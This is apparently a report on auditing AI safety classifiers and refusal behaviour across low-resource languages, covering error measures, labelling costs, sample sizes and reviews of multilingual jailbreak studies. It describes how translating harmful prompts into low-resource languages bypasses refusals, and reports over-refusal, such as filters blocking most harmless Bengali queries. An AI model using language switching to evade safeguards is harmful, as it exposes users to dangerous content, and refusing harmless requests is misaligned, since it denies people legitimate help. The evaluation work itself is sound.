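# Estimating the accuracy of AI safety classifiers and refusals in low-resource languages

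## What an auditor estimates and why labels run out

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually train the model to decline harmful requests. They also run a second model, called a safety classifier, guard model or safety filter, which marks each prompt or response as harmful or harmless so that the company can block it or send it to a human reviewer. Both safeguards make mistakes. To estimate how many, an auditor has to compare the system's decisions with labels, which are judgements by competent speakers, under a written policy, of whether each item is harmful.

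Error rates can vary widely between languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on harmful prompts machine-translated from English. The model complied with 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. A classifier called WildGuard labelled the responses as compliant or not, so these figures include its errors. An average over languages would hide these differences, so the auditor needs an error rate for each language, but in most languages hardly anyone has the labels needed to estimate it.

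### The two errors and how to count them

A safety classifier errs when it misses a harmful item (a false negative) or flags a harmless one (a false positive). FN and FP are the numbers of these errors, respectively, TP is the number of harmful items flagged, and TN is the number of harmless items passed. The table applies the four usual measures to an invented classifier that catches 90% of harmful items and flags 5% of harmless ones.

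| Measure | Formula | Test set: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless | Traffic: 200 harmful, 9,800 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 95% | 27% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 92% | 41% |

The two columns show the same classifier at different levels of prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on prevalence, but precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, depends on it heavily. A 5% false positive rate on 9,800 harmless messages produces 490 false alarms, against 180 harmful messages caught. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls along with precision.

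F1 can also hide large differences in recall between classifiers held to the same limit on false positives. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an item counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false positives. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their English-language classifier with a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and found nearly equal F1 on user requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When they set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 46.6%. An audit can avoid hiding such differences by reporting recall and the false positive rate separately, at the threshold in use.

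Existing classifiers differ in how their errors split between missing harmful content and flagging harmless content. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 wrongly flagged harmless content far more often than they missed harmful content. PolyGuard-8B was more balanced on prompts, missing 9.58% of harmful ones (a recall of about 90%) and flagging 9.11% of harmless ones.

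Refusal behaviour has the same two kinds of error. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe response, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. The attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmful prompts may not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still give an answer too vague or garbled to help anyone do harm.

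Researchers measure over-refusal much less often than attack success. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that only five measured over-refusal systematically. One of the five, CSRT, tested filters that block statistically improbable text, on the theory that attacks look odd. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries. A filter like that would also block many attacks in Bengali, so it would score well in an audit that measured only attack success.

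### What makes a language low-resource

Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard classification in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They counted each language's labelled datasets in two large catalogues and its Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for unlabelled text, and grouped the languages into six classes.

| Class | Resources | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
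|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no text or datasets | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Much text, fewer labelled datasets than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
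| 5 | Abundant text and labelled data | English, Spanish | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its resource class. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers by Ivanova's count and is in class 2, while Belarusian, with 5.1 million, is in class 3. Kiswahili is no higher than class 2 either. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) places every African language except Afrikaans in classes 0 to 2.

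The classes are six years old, and Wikipedia was never an ideal measure. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) re-sorts languages by the number of words they have in a large cleaned web corpus. It classes a language as low-resource if it has between 5 million and 2 billion words, and as extreme-low-resource if it has fewer than 5 million. Saraiki and Kituba have very little text in the corpus, though each has millions of speakers.

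Researchers use "low-resource" more loosely than either scheme does. Mustafa and Wu say that Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers, is commonly considered low-resource, while *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) calls it mid-resource and Joshi and colleagues put it in class 3. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers on language processing and found "low-resource" or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages, with no consistent basis in speaker numbers or vitality. Their index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text, models, benchmarks and reference works available, and nearly 74% score below 10.

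All these schemes count text and tools, but an auditor runs short of annotators first. Mustafa and Wu treat limited annotation capacity as part of a separate, institutional kind of scarcity, which can affect a language even if it has a large web corpus. In this report, a "low-resource" language is one with little digital text, few annotated datasets and few available annotators, however many people speak it.

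### Why a label costs so much

A labeller has to read the language well, understand a policy probably written in English, and agree to spend hours reading threats, sexual abuse and incitement. Few people meet all three conditions in a language without an annotation industry. Mustafa and Wu report that AfriHate, a hate speech dataset of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions and outside funding to build. In some of its languages, the hate speech class still holds fewer than 200 items. The professionals who adapted the prompts for RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, earned between 19 and 54 dollars an hour. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and found that safety methods built for English rely on large annotated datasets that most languages do not have.

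Dialects increase the number of labels an auditor needs. AraSafe collected Arabic prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries, but roughly two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt, so its labels are of little use for estimating accuracy in Moroccan or Gulf Arabic. Many people also mix languages within a sentence. In Mustafa and Wu's review, 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks account for neither dialects nor language mixing.

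Labellers also disagree, partly over meaning and partly over policy. Agreement is not always lower in languages with less data. In a shared task on hate speech that Mustafa and Wu describe, agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect was 0.633 for Bodo, the lowest-resource of the four languages, and 0.366 for English. Disagreements over policy are harder to resolve. When Ovalle and colleagues had two language models compare ten public benchmark sets with their own safety policy, both models flagged about 16% of the original labels as conflicting with it. The Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety includes seven categories of country-specific harm, such as regional separatism, that two widely used Western taxonomies lack. A classifier can have high recall under one policy and low recall under another, so the auditor has to decide whose policy applies before paying for any labels.

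### Three quantities that all pass for accuracy

An estimand is the exact quantity a statistician wants to estimate, including the population of items it refers to. Reports on AI safety often don't state the estimand, and readers then mistake a number about one population for a number about another.

Accuracy on a fixed benchmark is the easiest to estimate, because the population is the list of test items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's announcement of the guide, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, since a different draw of questions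 would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Accuracy on real traffic in a language means accuracy on the messages its speakers actually send, with their slang, spelling and natural frequency of harmful content. A benchmark estimates this only if its items resemble a random sample of those messages, and few benchmarks meet that condition. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's internal activations, found that low false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to other legitimate requests on the same topics. Ovalle and colleagues tell users of their classifier to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false positive rates in production may differ from the benchmark's. An auditor following this advice for 200 languages would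 need a labelled sample in each one.

Resistance to deliberate attack has no natural population to sample from, so somebody has to define one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that the quantity it estimates depends on a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, and what resources and information they have. The number of attempts also matters. A prompt that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, so a one-try rate and a ten-try rate measure different quantities. The judge that scores the responses adds further error. Attack success rates for two languages are not comparable if the prompts, number of tries or judges differ, however many prompts are used in each language.

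A system can do well on one of these quantities and badly on another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of production traffic that Anthropic's classifiers refused (0.05%) and also tests the classifiers against more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks.

### Ten thousand labels for 200 languages

Suppose the auditor wants recall on real traffic. Each harmful item in the sample is either caught or missed. If the true recall is p and the auditor checks n harmful items picked at random, the estimated recall varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

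√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and about 95% of samples give an estimate within that distance of the true value. NIST's formula for the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, applied here to outcomes of 0 and 1.

Suppose an auditor has 200 languages to cover and money for 10,000 labels, or 50 per language. Assume that true recall is 90% in every language and, for now, that all 50 items are harmful. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 points, which gives a margin of about 8 points either way. A measured recall of 90% is therefore compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 82% to 98%. Even this symmetric margin is rough with so few items and a rate so near 100%, and other intervals do better. Comparisons between languages are less precise still. If recall is 90% in one language and 80% in another, the margin on the difference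 is about 14 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference itself.

Published samples can be even smaller. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports rates of harmful responses based on 26 conversations in Afrikaans, 13 in English and nine in isiXhosa. Each isiXhosa conversation therefore changes that language's rate by 11 percentage points.

To reach a margin of 3 points the auditor can turn the formula round:

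n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384 harmful items per language.

At that rate, covering 200 languages takes 76,800 labels, nearly eight times the budget. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

In practice the auditor has to find the harmful items, which we have so far taken as given, and most messages are harmless. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the user turns as toxic, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, two older collections. These are rates of classifier flags, not true prevalence. A second tool, Detoxify, gave 4.1% for ShareChat, excluding the languages it does not support. These data don't show the prevalence in Tajik or Zulu, but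 2% is a reasonable working figure.

If 2% of messages are harmful, finding 384 harmful ones by random sampling means labelling about 19,200 messages per language, or 3.84 million across 200 languages. One person reading a message a minute would need 320 hours for each language, or eight working weeks. Having three people read every message, so that the auditor can see where they disagree, would triple that. A large company could afford the wages, but finding readers in all 200 languages would be harder.

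With the actual budget of 50 random messages per language, the auditor can expect one harmful message in each language, which is far too few to estimate that language's recall. The chance of finding none is 0.98^50, or 36%, so the auditor could not calculate recall at all in about 73 of the 200 languages. Together, the languages would yield about 200 harmful messages, enough to estimate average recall to within about 4 points.

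An auditor with too few human labels can use three statistical approaches. The first is to choose items by a better method than simple random sampling, such as stratified sampling, which samples separately from groups such as messages with high and low classifier scores. The second is to have a judge model (a language model in place of a human labeller) label everything cheaply, and to use the human labels to measure its errors. The third is to use data from other languages through small area estimation, a family of methods that survey statisticians use for districts with too few respondents of their own.

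## Experiments on how refusal differs between languages

Data from other languages can help an auditor only if error rates follow some pattern across languages. An auditor cannot infer a language's refusal rate from its resource class, because experiments have found too many exceptions. Most researchers have expected models to become less safe as a language's resources shrink, and the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites "a consistent body of work" in support. The early experiments fit that expectation well, and the exceptions came from later ones that tested more models and languages.

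### The 2023 findings

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, an English benchmark, to GPT-4 in English and in machine translation into 12 other languages. They translated the answers back into English, and human annotators marked each one as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. The table gives the results for English and the four low-resource languages among them.

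| Language | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Any of the four low-resource languages | 79.04% | 20.96% | – |

The 79% in the last row became the best-known number in this field. It counts a request as a success if at least one of the four languages drew an unsafe answer, so each request had four chances, compared with one in English. The average over the four languages is 35%. If the outcomes in the four languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been 1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840), or 84%. For the four high-resource languages, the average is 3.4% and the combined rate is 11.0%. Yong and colleagues defined the combined rate to measure how often an attacker who can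 try several languages succeeds. It doesn't estimate the rate for any one language, and adding more languages can raise it but never lower it.

About two thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, either garbled or irrelevant. If an auditor counts only the clear answers, Hmong becomes the least safe of the four languages, with 86% of those answers unsafe, compared with 76% in Zulu.

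In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English with translations by native speakers into nine other languages. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, translated the answers into English with Google Translate, and had GPT-4 label the translations as unsafe, safe or invalid. When users asked in their own language without trying to defeat the safeguards, harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced a third benchmark that month, XSafety, and also found that all four models tested were less safe outside English.

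More recent models have done better on plain translated prompts. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* tested models on MultiJail prompts and labelled the answers by hand. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with rates of 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 75 prompts in six languages, using a small classifier to judge the answers. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other five languages. The paper contrasts this with the 79% from 2023, but Yong and colleagues' 35% average is the closer comparison. With 75 prompts per language, the difference between Tagalog (6.7%) and Swahili (10.7%) is three answers.

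The test began with 100 prompts. The paper set aside those asking for copyrighted text because Llama reproduced English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. A low unsafe rate on those prompts in Yoruba would have reflected the model's poor Yoruba rather than safer behavior.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An attack success rate in Swahili depends on how cautious the model is in general, how hard the prompts are, how good the translations are and how the model handles Swahili. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors. They ran the 315 MultiJail prompts in all ten languages, ten times each, on 61 model configurations, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored each response from 0 to 5. They counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe and 1 to 3 as unsafe, and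 treated the 0.7% of responses that were invalid or missing as missing data.

The 61 configurations come from running 16 base models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four randomness settings each. Most are the cheaper models in each company's range. Each model behaves similarly across its settings, so the effective sample size is closer to 16 than 61.

The analysis rests on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. An exam board wants to know how able a student is even when students sit different papers, so it estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response is a correct answer:

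P(safe) = σ( a_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, and more than 50% when the model's ability exceeds the prompt's difficulty.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | General safety of model j |
| δ_jL | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) model j is in language L than its general level predicts |
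| β_i | Difficulty of prompt i in English |
| γ_L | Extra difficulty that language L adds to every prompt for every model |
| τ_iL | Extra difficulty of prompt i in language L that the other terms do not explain |
| a_i | How sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition. In an invented example, a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has β = 0 and a = 2.7, which is about the average value of a in the study. The chance of a safe response in English is σ(2.7), or 94%. In a language with γ = 0.3, it falls to 87%. If the prompt is also unusually hard in that language (τ = 0.6), the chance falls to 57%, and if the model is also weak in that language (δ = −0.1), it falls to 50%.

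The responses alone cannot determine all these terms. Adding 0.1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.1 from every Swahili τ leaves every prediction unchanged, so deciding whether Swahili is harder overall or these particular prompts are harder in Swahili requires an assumption. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a prior that pulls τ towards zero unless the data strongly support a value further from zero.

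The method for choosing anchors, the prompts assumed not to shift between languages, was tested on simulated data. When the simulated shifts resembled those in the real estimates, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors did shift, which was much better than random selection. When half of all prompts became harder, 60% of the anchors were wrong, which was worse than random selection. Poor translation could plausibly cause such a one-sided shift, and the model's estimate of the language's own effect would then include part of the damage from translation.

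Even so, the prompt-by-language term captures some real differences in how hard particular prompts are in each language. After adjusting for each language's general effect, 44% of non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Prompts about theft and weapons stood out, and a few of the most extreme values came from mistranslated prompts.

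### When English is the least safe language

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. OpenAI's models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe responses in Swahili or Javanese. If chance determined which of the ten languages had the highest rate, it would be English for about one model in ten. Counting one configuration per base model, it was English for six of 16.

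The size of the reversal varies widely. Across its 16 configurations, Grok gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the eight configurations without a reasoning step, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3%, so its reversal involves far fewer unsafe responses.

A model might look safe in Bengali only because it does not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by having a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, flag responses in which Grok had failed to understand the language. Excluding those responses raised the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 16.1% in Javanese and from 12.3% to 12.5% in Bengali, while the English rate stayed at about 22%. They also read 300 prompt-response pairs from the configurations that were worst in English and confirmed the labels. The English responses complied in detail, while their low-resource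 counterparts were short refusals. The automatic check counted any engagement with the content as understanding, so it could miss a harmless answer to a misread question. The short refusals are harder to explain by misunderstanding, since a model has to recognise a request as harmful to refuse it.

Weaker models can appear safe in a low-resource language only because they don't understand the prompts. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports attack success rates in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, along with a comprehension rate. Aya 101's attack success rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but the paper attributes this to poor comprehension, since the model's comprehension rate in Yoruba was just 0.28. It gives the same explanation for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. GPT-4o mini's attack success rate was higher in Yoruba (41%) than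 in English (18%). An audit that reports a low unsafe rate in a low-resource language should also report the comprehension rate.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared ten languages and also found the reversal in one model. English was one of the least safe languages for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but the safest for the open models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on XSafety, they again found that 22 of 53 configurations were worst in English, but eight configurations of GPT models had replaced eight of Grok. Which models show the reversal therefore depends partly on the prompts.

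Nobody has a tested explanation for these differences. Both benchmarks' prompts were translated from English, and such prompts may work best in English. That effect should shift every developer's models in the same direction, but on MultiJail they did not all shift the same way. Developers may also have trained their models to balance helpfulness and caution differently.

*Lumen-bench* (2026) tested a wider range of models, all 30 of which can call software tools. Under one of its two system prompts, 14 models violated its safety rules more often in Hindi than in English, as expected, but four did so less often and 12 did so equally often.

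### Predicting a language without its data

An auditor with no labels in a language would like to predict the error rate in that language from other languages. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by withholding all the data for one language at a time, fitting the model to the other nine, and predicting which responses in the missing language would be safe. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly picked safe response as more likely to be safe than a randomly picked unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

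| Predictor | AUC, whole language withheld | AUC, random 20% of responses withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Item response model | 0.875 | 0.939 |
| Same model without τ | 0.875 | 0.887 |
| Each model's overall rate | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Each prompt's rate in each language | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Each model's rate in each language | 0.500 | 0.711 |
| Each language's rate | 0.500 | 0.529 |

The item response model did well on held-out languages, with AUCs from 0.765 to 0.910. Its lead over the predictors in the last three rows means less than it seems to, because those predictors need data from the held-out language and can do no better than chance without it. Each prompt's average rate over the other nine languages would have been a stronger baseline, but the comparison did not include it.

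Dropping τ made no difference when all data from a language was missing. Without that data, the model could not learn which prompts go wrong in that language, so its success came from estimates of how cautious each tested model is and how difficult each prompt is in general.

AUC also measures only how well the model ranks prompts. Suppose the model predicts a 95% chance of a safe response to one prompt and 90% to another, and the true chances are 60% and 50%. The order is right, but the predicted unsafe rate is far too low. The term γ for the new language would correct the overall level, but estimating it requires the missing data. An AUC of 0.875 is therefore good evidence that an auditor can find the riskiest prompts for a new language in advance, but weak evidence of how accurately anyone can predict that language's attack success rate.

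### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), the widest of these comparisons, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone works for Welo Data (2026), a data company with a commercial interest in the finding. The study's bypass rate is the percentage of prompts answered safely in English that the same model answered unsafely in translation. This excludes prompts that the model answered unsafely even in English. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

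Bypass rates were much higher in some language families than in others, and these were broadly the same families across models. Migone warns that this shared pattern is hard to separate from the effect of degenerate translation, because translations also tended to break down in the families with high bypass rates. The models also differed in how the languages ranked by bypass rate, and these differences remained under every control in the study.

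Migone also computed the bypass rates under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, even though all three schemes used the same responses. A hypothetical example with two models and 100 prompts, half blatantly harmful and half borderline, shows one way this can happen. In English, Model A answers all 100 prompts safely, while Model B answers safely on all 50 blatant prompts but only ten of the borderline ones.

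| Prompts counted | Model A: unsafe in translation | Model B: unsafe in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant, safe in English | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Borderline, safe in English | 30 of 50 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| All that the model itself answered safely in English | 40 of 100 (40%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Only the 60 that both models answered safely in English | 16 of 60 (27%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
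| Blatant and borderline weighted equally | 40% | 50% |

Model A is safer than Model B on both kinds of prompt, but it has the higher bypass rate in the third row. This is because Model A's rate includes 50 borderline prompts that it refused in English, and these are the most likely to bypass refusal when translated. Model B answered most of them in English, so those aren't counted in its rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An auditor who compares models by a conditional rate should either use the same prompts for every model or weight the kinds of prompt the same way for each.

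Conditioning on a single English answer can also make random variation look like an effect of language. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to any prompt 10% of the time, at random, in every language. Its bypass rate will be 10% even though language has no effect. Such randomness is common. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Erik Larsen that 18% to 28% of prompts changed outcome when only the random seed or temperature setting changed. Researchers can correct for this by asking each question in English twice and subtracting the "bypass rate" between the two English runs from the rate measured between languages.

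### Measuring both kinds of refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. It tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was a refusal. The languages were sorted by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

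| Refusal of harmful requests | 10 high-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The seven languages in between averaged 78.9%. In the low-resource languages, the models refused 9.8% of harmless requests on average, so they had not stopped refusing altogether, and they still distinguished harmful from harmless requests to some extent. The judge misclassified answers as refusals more often than the reverse, so true refusal rates were probably somewhat lower.

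Refusal rates for safe and unsafe prompts can also vary independently between languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two open models in English and 11 other languages. One model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in nearly every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

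*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that compliance is not the same as harm, and measures of the two can differ widely for the same model. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful prompts in Yoruba, according to the classifier WildGuard. In the 75-prompt test described above, the same model gave unsafe answers in Yoruba at most 10.7% of the time. An auditor who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge its uncertainty. The tests used different prompts and judges, and the first counted compliance while the second counted unsafe content. The second judge was also a very small classifier, and any harmful Yoruba it missed would have lowered its figure.

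### What happens inside the models

Two of the 2026 studies examined the models' internal activations to find out why refusal fails, and reached different conclusions. Both subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts, which gives a direction along which harmful prompts tend to score higher.

Aziz and colleagues computed this direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the low-resource ones. Harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, even where the model seldom refused. But the harmful prompts scored lower than they did in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the level at which the model refuses. The researchers concluded that the models detect the harm but fail to refuse.

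Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then wrote a culturally localised version of each. The researchers took the direction from English alone and calculated how much of it the corresponding difference in each African language reproduced, where 100% means the English signal carried over in full. The figure was below 10% for most model-language pairs and negative for several. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27% for the literal translations and 28% for the localised versions. The researchers conclude that the models they tested have no universal representation of harm that covers these languages.

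The results disagree partly because the two teams used different measures. A signal can shrink to a tenth of its size and still separate harmful from harmless prompts well if the scores within each group also vary little. The negative values are harder to reconcile, because along those directions harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The teams also used different prompts, and one used a pooled direction while the other used a direction from English alone. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, removing the pooled direction suppressed refusals more than removing the English one in two of the three models, so the pooled direction may be a better instrument.

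Oppong and colleagues did not count refusals, so their percentages are not refusal rates. An auditor can't use "10% of the English signal" to calculate how many harmful requests a model answered.

### From resource class to refusal rate, and from test to user

On average, models tend to be less safe in groups of languages with fewer resources. Their ability in a language also seems to matter. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, models' general accuracy in a language had a correlation of −0.70 with their unsafe rate in it. However, individual languages do not always follow the resource trend. GPT-4 in 2023 gave unsafe answers to 6.5% of prompts in Hindi, which Yong and colleagues classed as high-resource, and to 2.3% in Ukrainian, which they classed as mid-resource. Bengali was Grok's safest language. Japanese was among the three least safe languages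 in *All Languages Matter*, although Aziz and colleagues class it as high-resource.

Papers disagree about Hindi's resource class, as they do about Bengali's. Yong and colleagues class it as high-resource, Aziz and colleagues class it as medium-resource, and *All Languages Matter* classes it as "very low-resource" based on its share of models' training data. A finding about "low-resource languages" may not hold if the list of those languages changes. Predicting a language's error rate from its resource class will work reasonably well on average but will sometimes be badly wrong, and the relationship will need to be fitted separately for each model.

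None of these experiments estimates how often real users receive unsafe answers. Their prompts come mostly from English benchmarks, every prompt counts equally, and nearly all are meant to be harmful. Some may not be, since GPT-5.2 judged 45 of the 315 MultiJail prompts harmless or mostly harmless when Zhang and colleagues had it rate them. The mix of requests can also change the rate of unsafe answers several times over. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts about theft and 2% of all others. On a test set that is half theft prompts, its attack success rate is 11%. If only 5% of the harmful requests that people actually send are about theft, the rate is 2.9%. Estimating the rate for Hausa speakers therefore requires a sample of what they ask.

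## Benchmark tests of safety classifiers across languages

Most tests of safety classifiers, like most tests of refusal, start from English prompts. A developer translates a labelled English test set, applies the original labels to the translations, runs the classifier at a chosen threshold and computes one score per language. Each of these steps can change the score, sometimes by more than the differences between classifiers.

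### How a test is built

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) followed this method closely in *PolyGuard*, which presents a classifier of the same name for 17 languages. They had GPT-4o translate about 1,725 English prompts with model responses into 16 languages, criticise its own translations and revise them. They then copied the English labels to the translations.

To check the result, three paid annotators judged each of 50 items per language. Half of these came from the training data, so the check covered only about 25 test items per language. The majority label for an English item nearly always matched the majority label for its translation, so the translations mostly preserved the labels. Individual annotators agreed much less about whether an item was harmful, which leaves the labels themselves open to dispute. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the translated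 items ranged from 0.33 in Dutch to 0.48 in Czech.

The choice of labelling policy also affects classifiers' scores. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o label the English prompts in the XSafety benchmark twice, once under each of two classifiers' policies. A third classifier, Google's Perspective API for toxicity, had an F1 of 27.6% against one set of labels and 33.9% against the other.

The threshold can matter far more. Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, marks items as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, while loose mode counts them as safe. Qwen (2025) tested both modes on the toxicity benchmark RTP-LX. Switching the largest model from strict to loose lowered its F1 from 88.9% to 77.4% in Spanish and from 88.4% to 43.5% in Arabic, widening the gap between the two languages from 0.5 to 33.9 points.

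No single mode is best on every test. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which documents a newer classifier, reports that the same Qwen3Guard model averages 87.1% in loose mode and 78.9% in strict mode on a multilingual test. Qwen attributes such reversals to differences in labelling policy between test sets. Its own averages use whichever mode scored higher on each set, which gives 90.0% on seven sets of English prompts. Using either mode throughout would give about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%. The lower figure is more realistic because an operator has to pick a mode before seeing the labels.

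### Languages claimed and languages tested

The table compares three classifiers by what their developers claim and what the developers tested. The best and worst scores cover only languages with their own score, and no developer reported intervals for these scores.

| | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | CREST-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages claimed | 17 | 119 | 100 |
| Languages in main tests | 17 | 40 on RTP-LX, 17 on PolyGuard's test | 24 |
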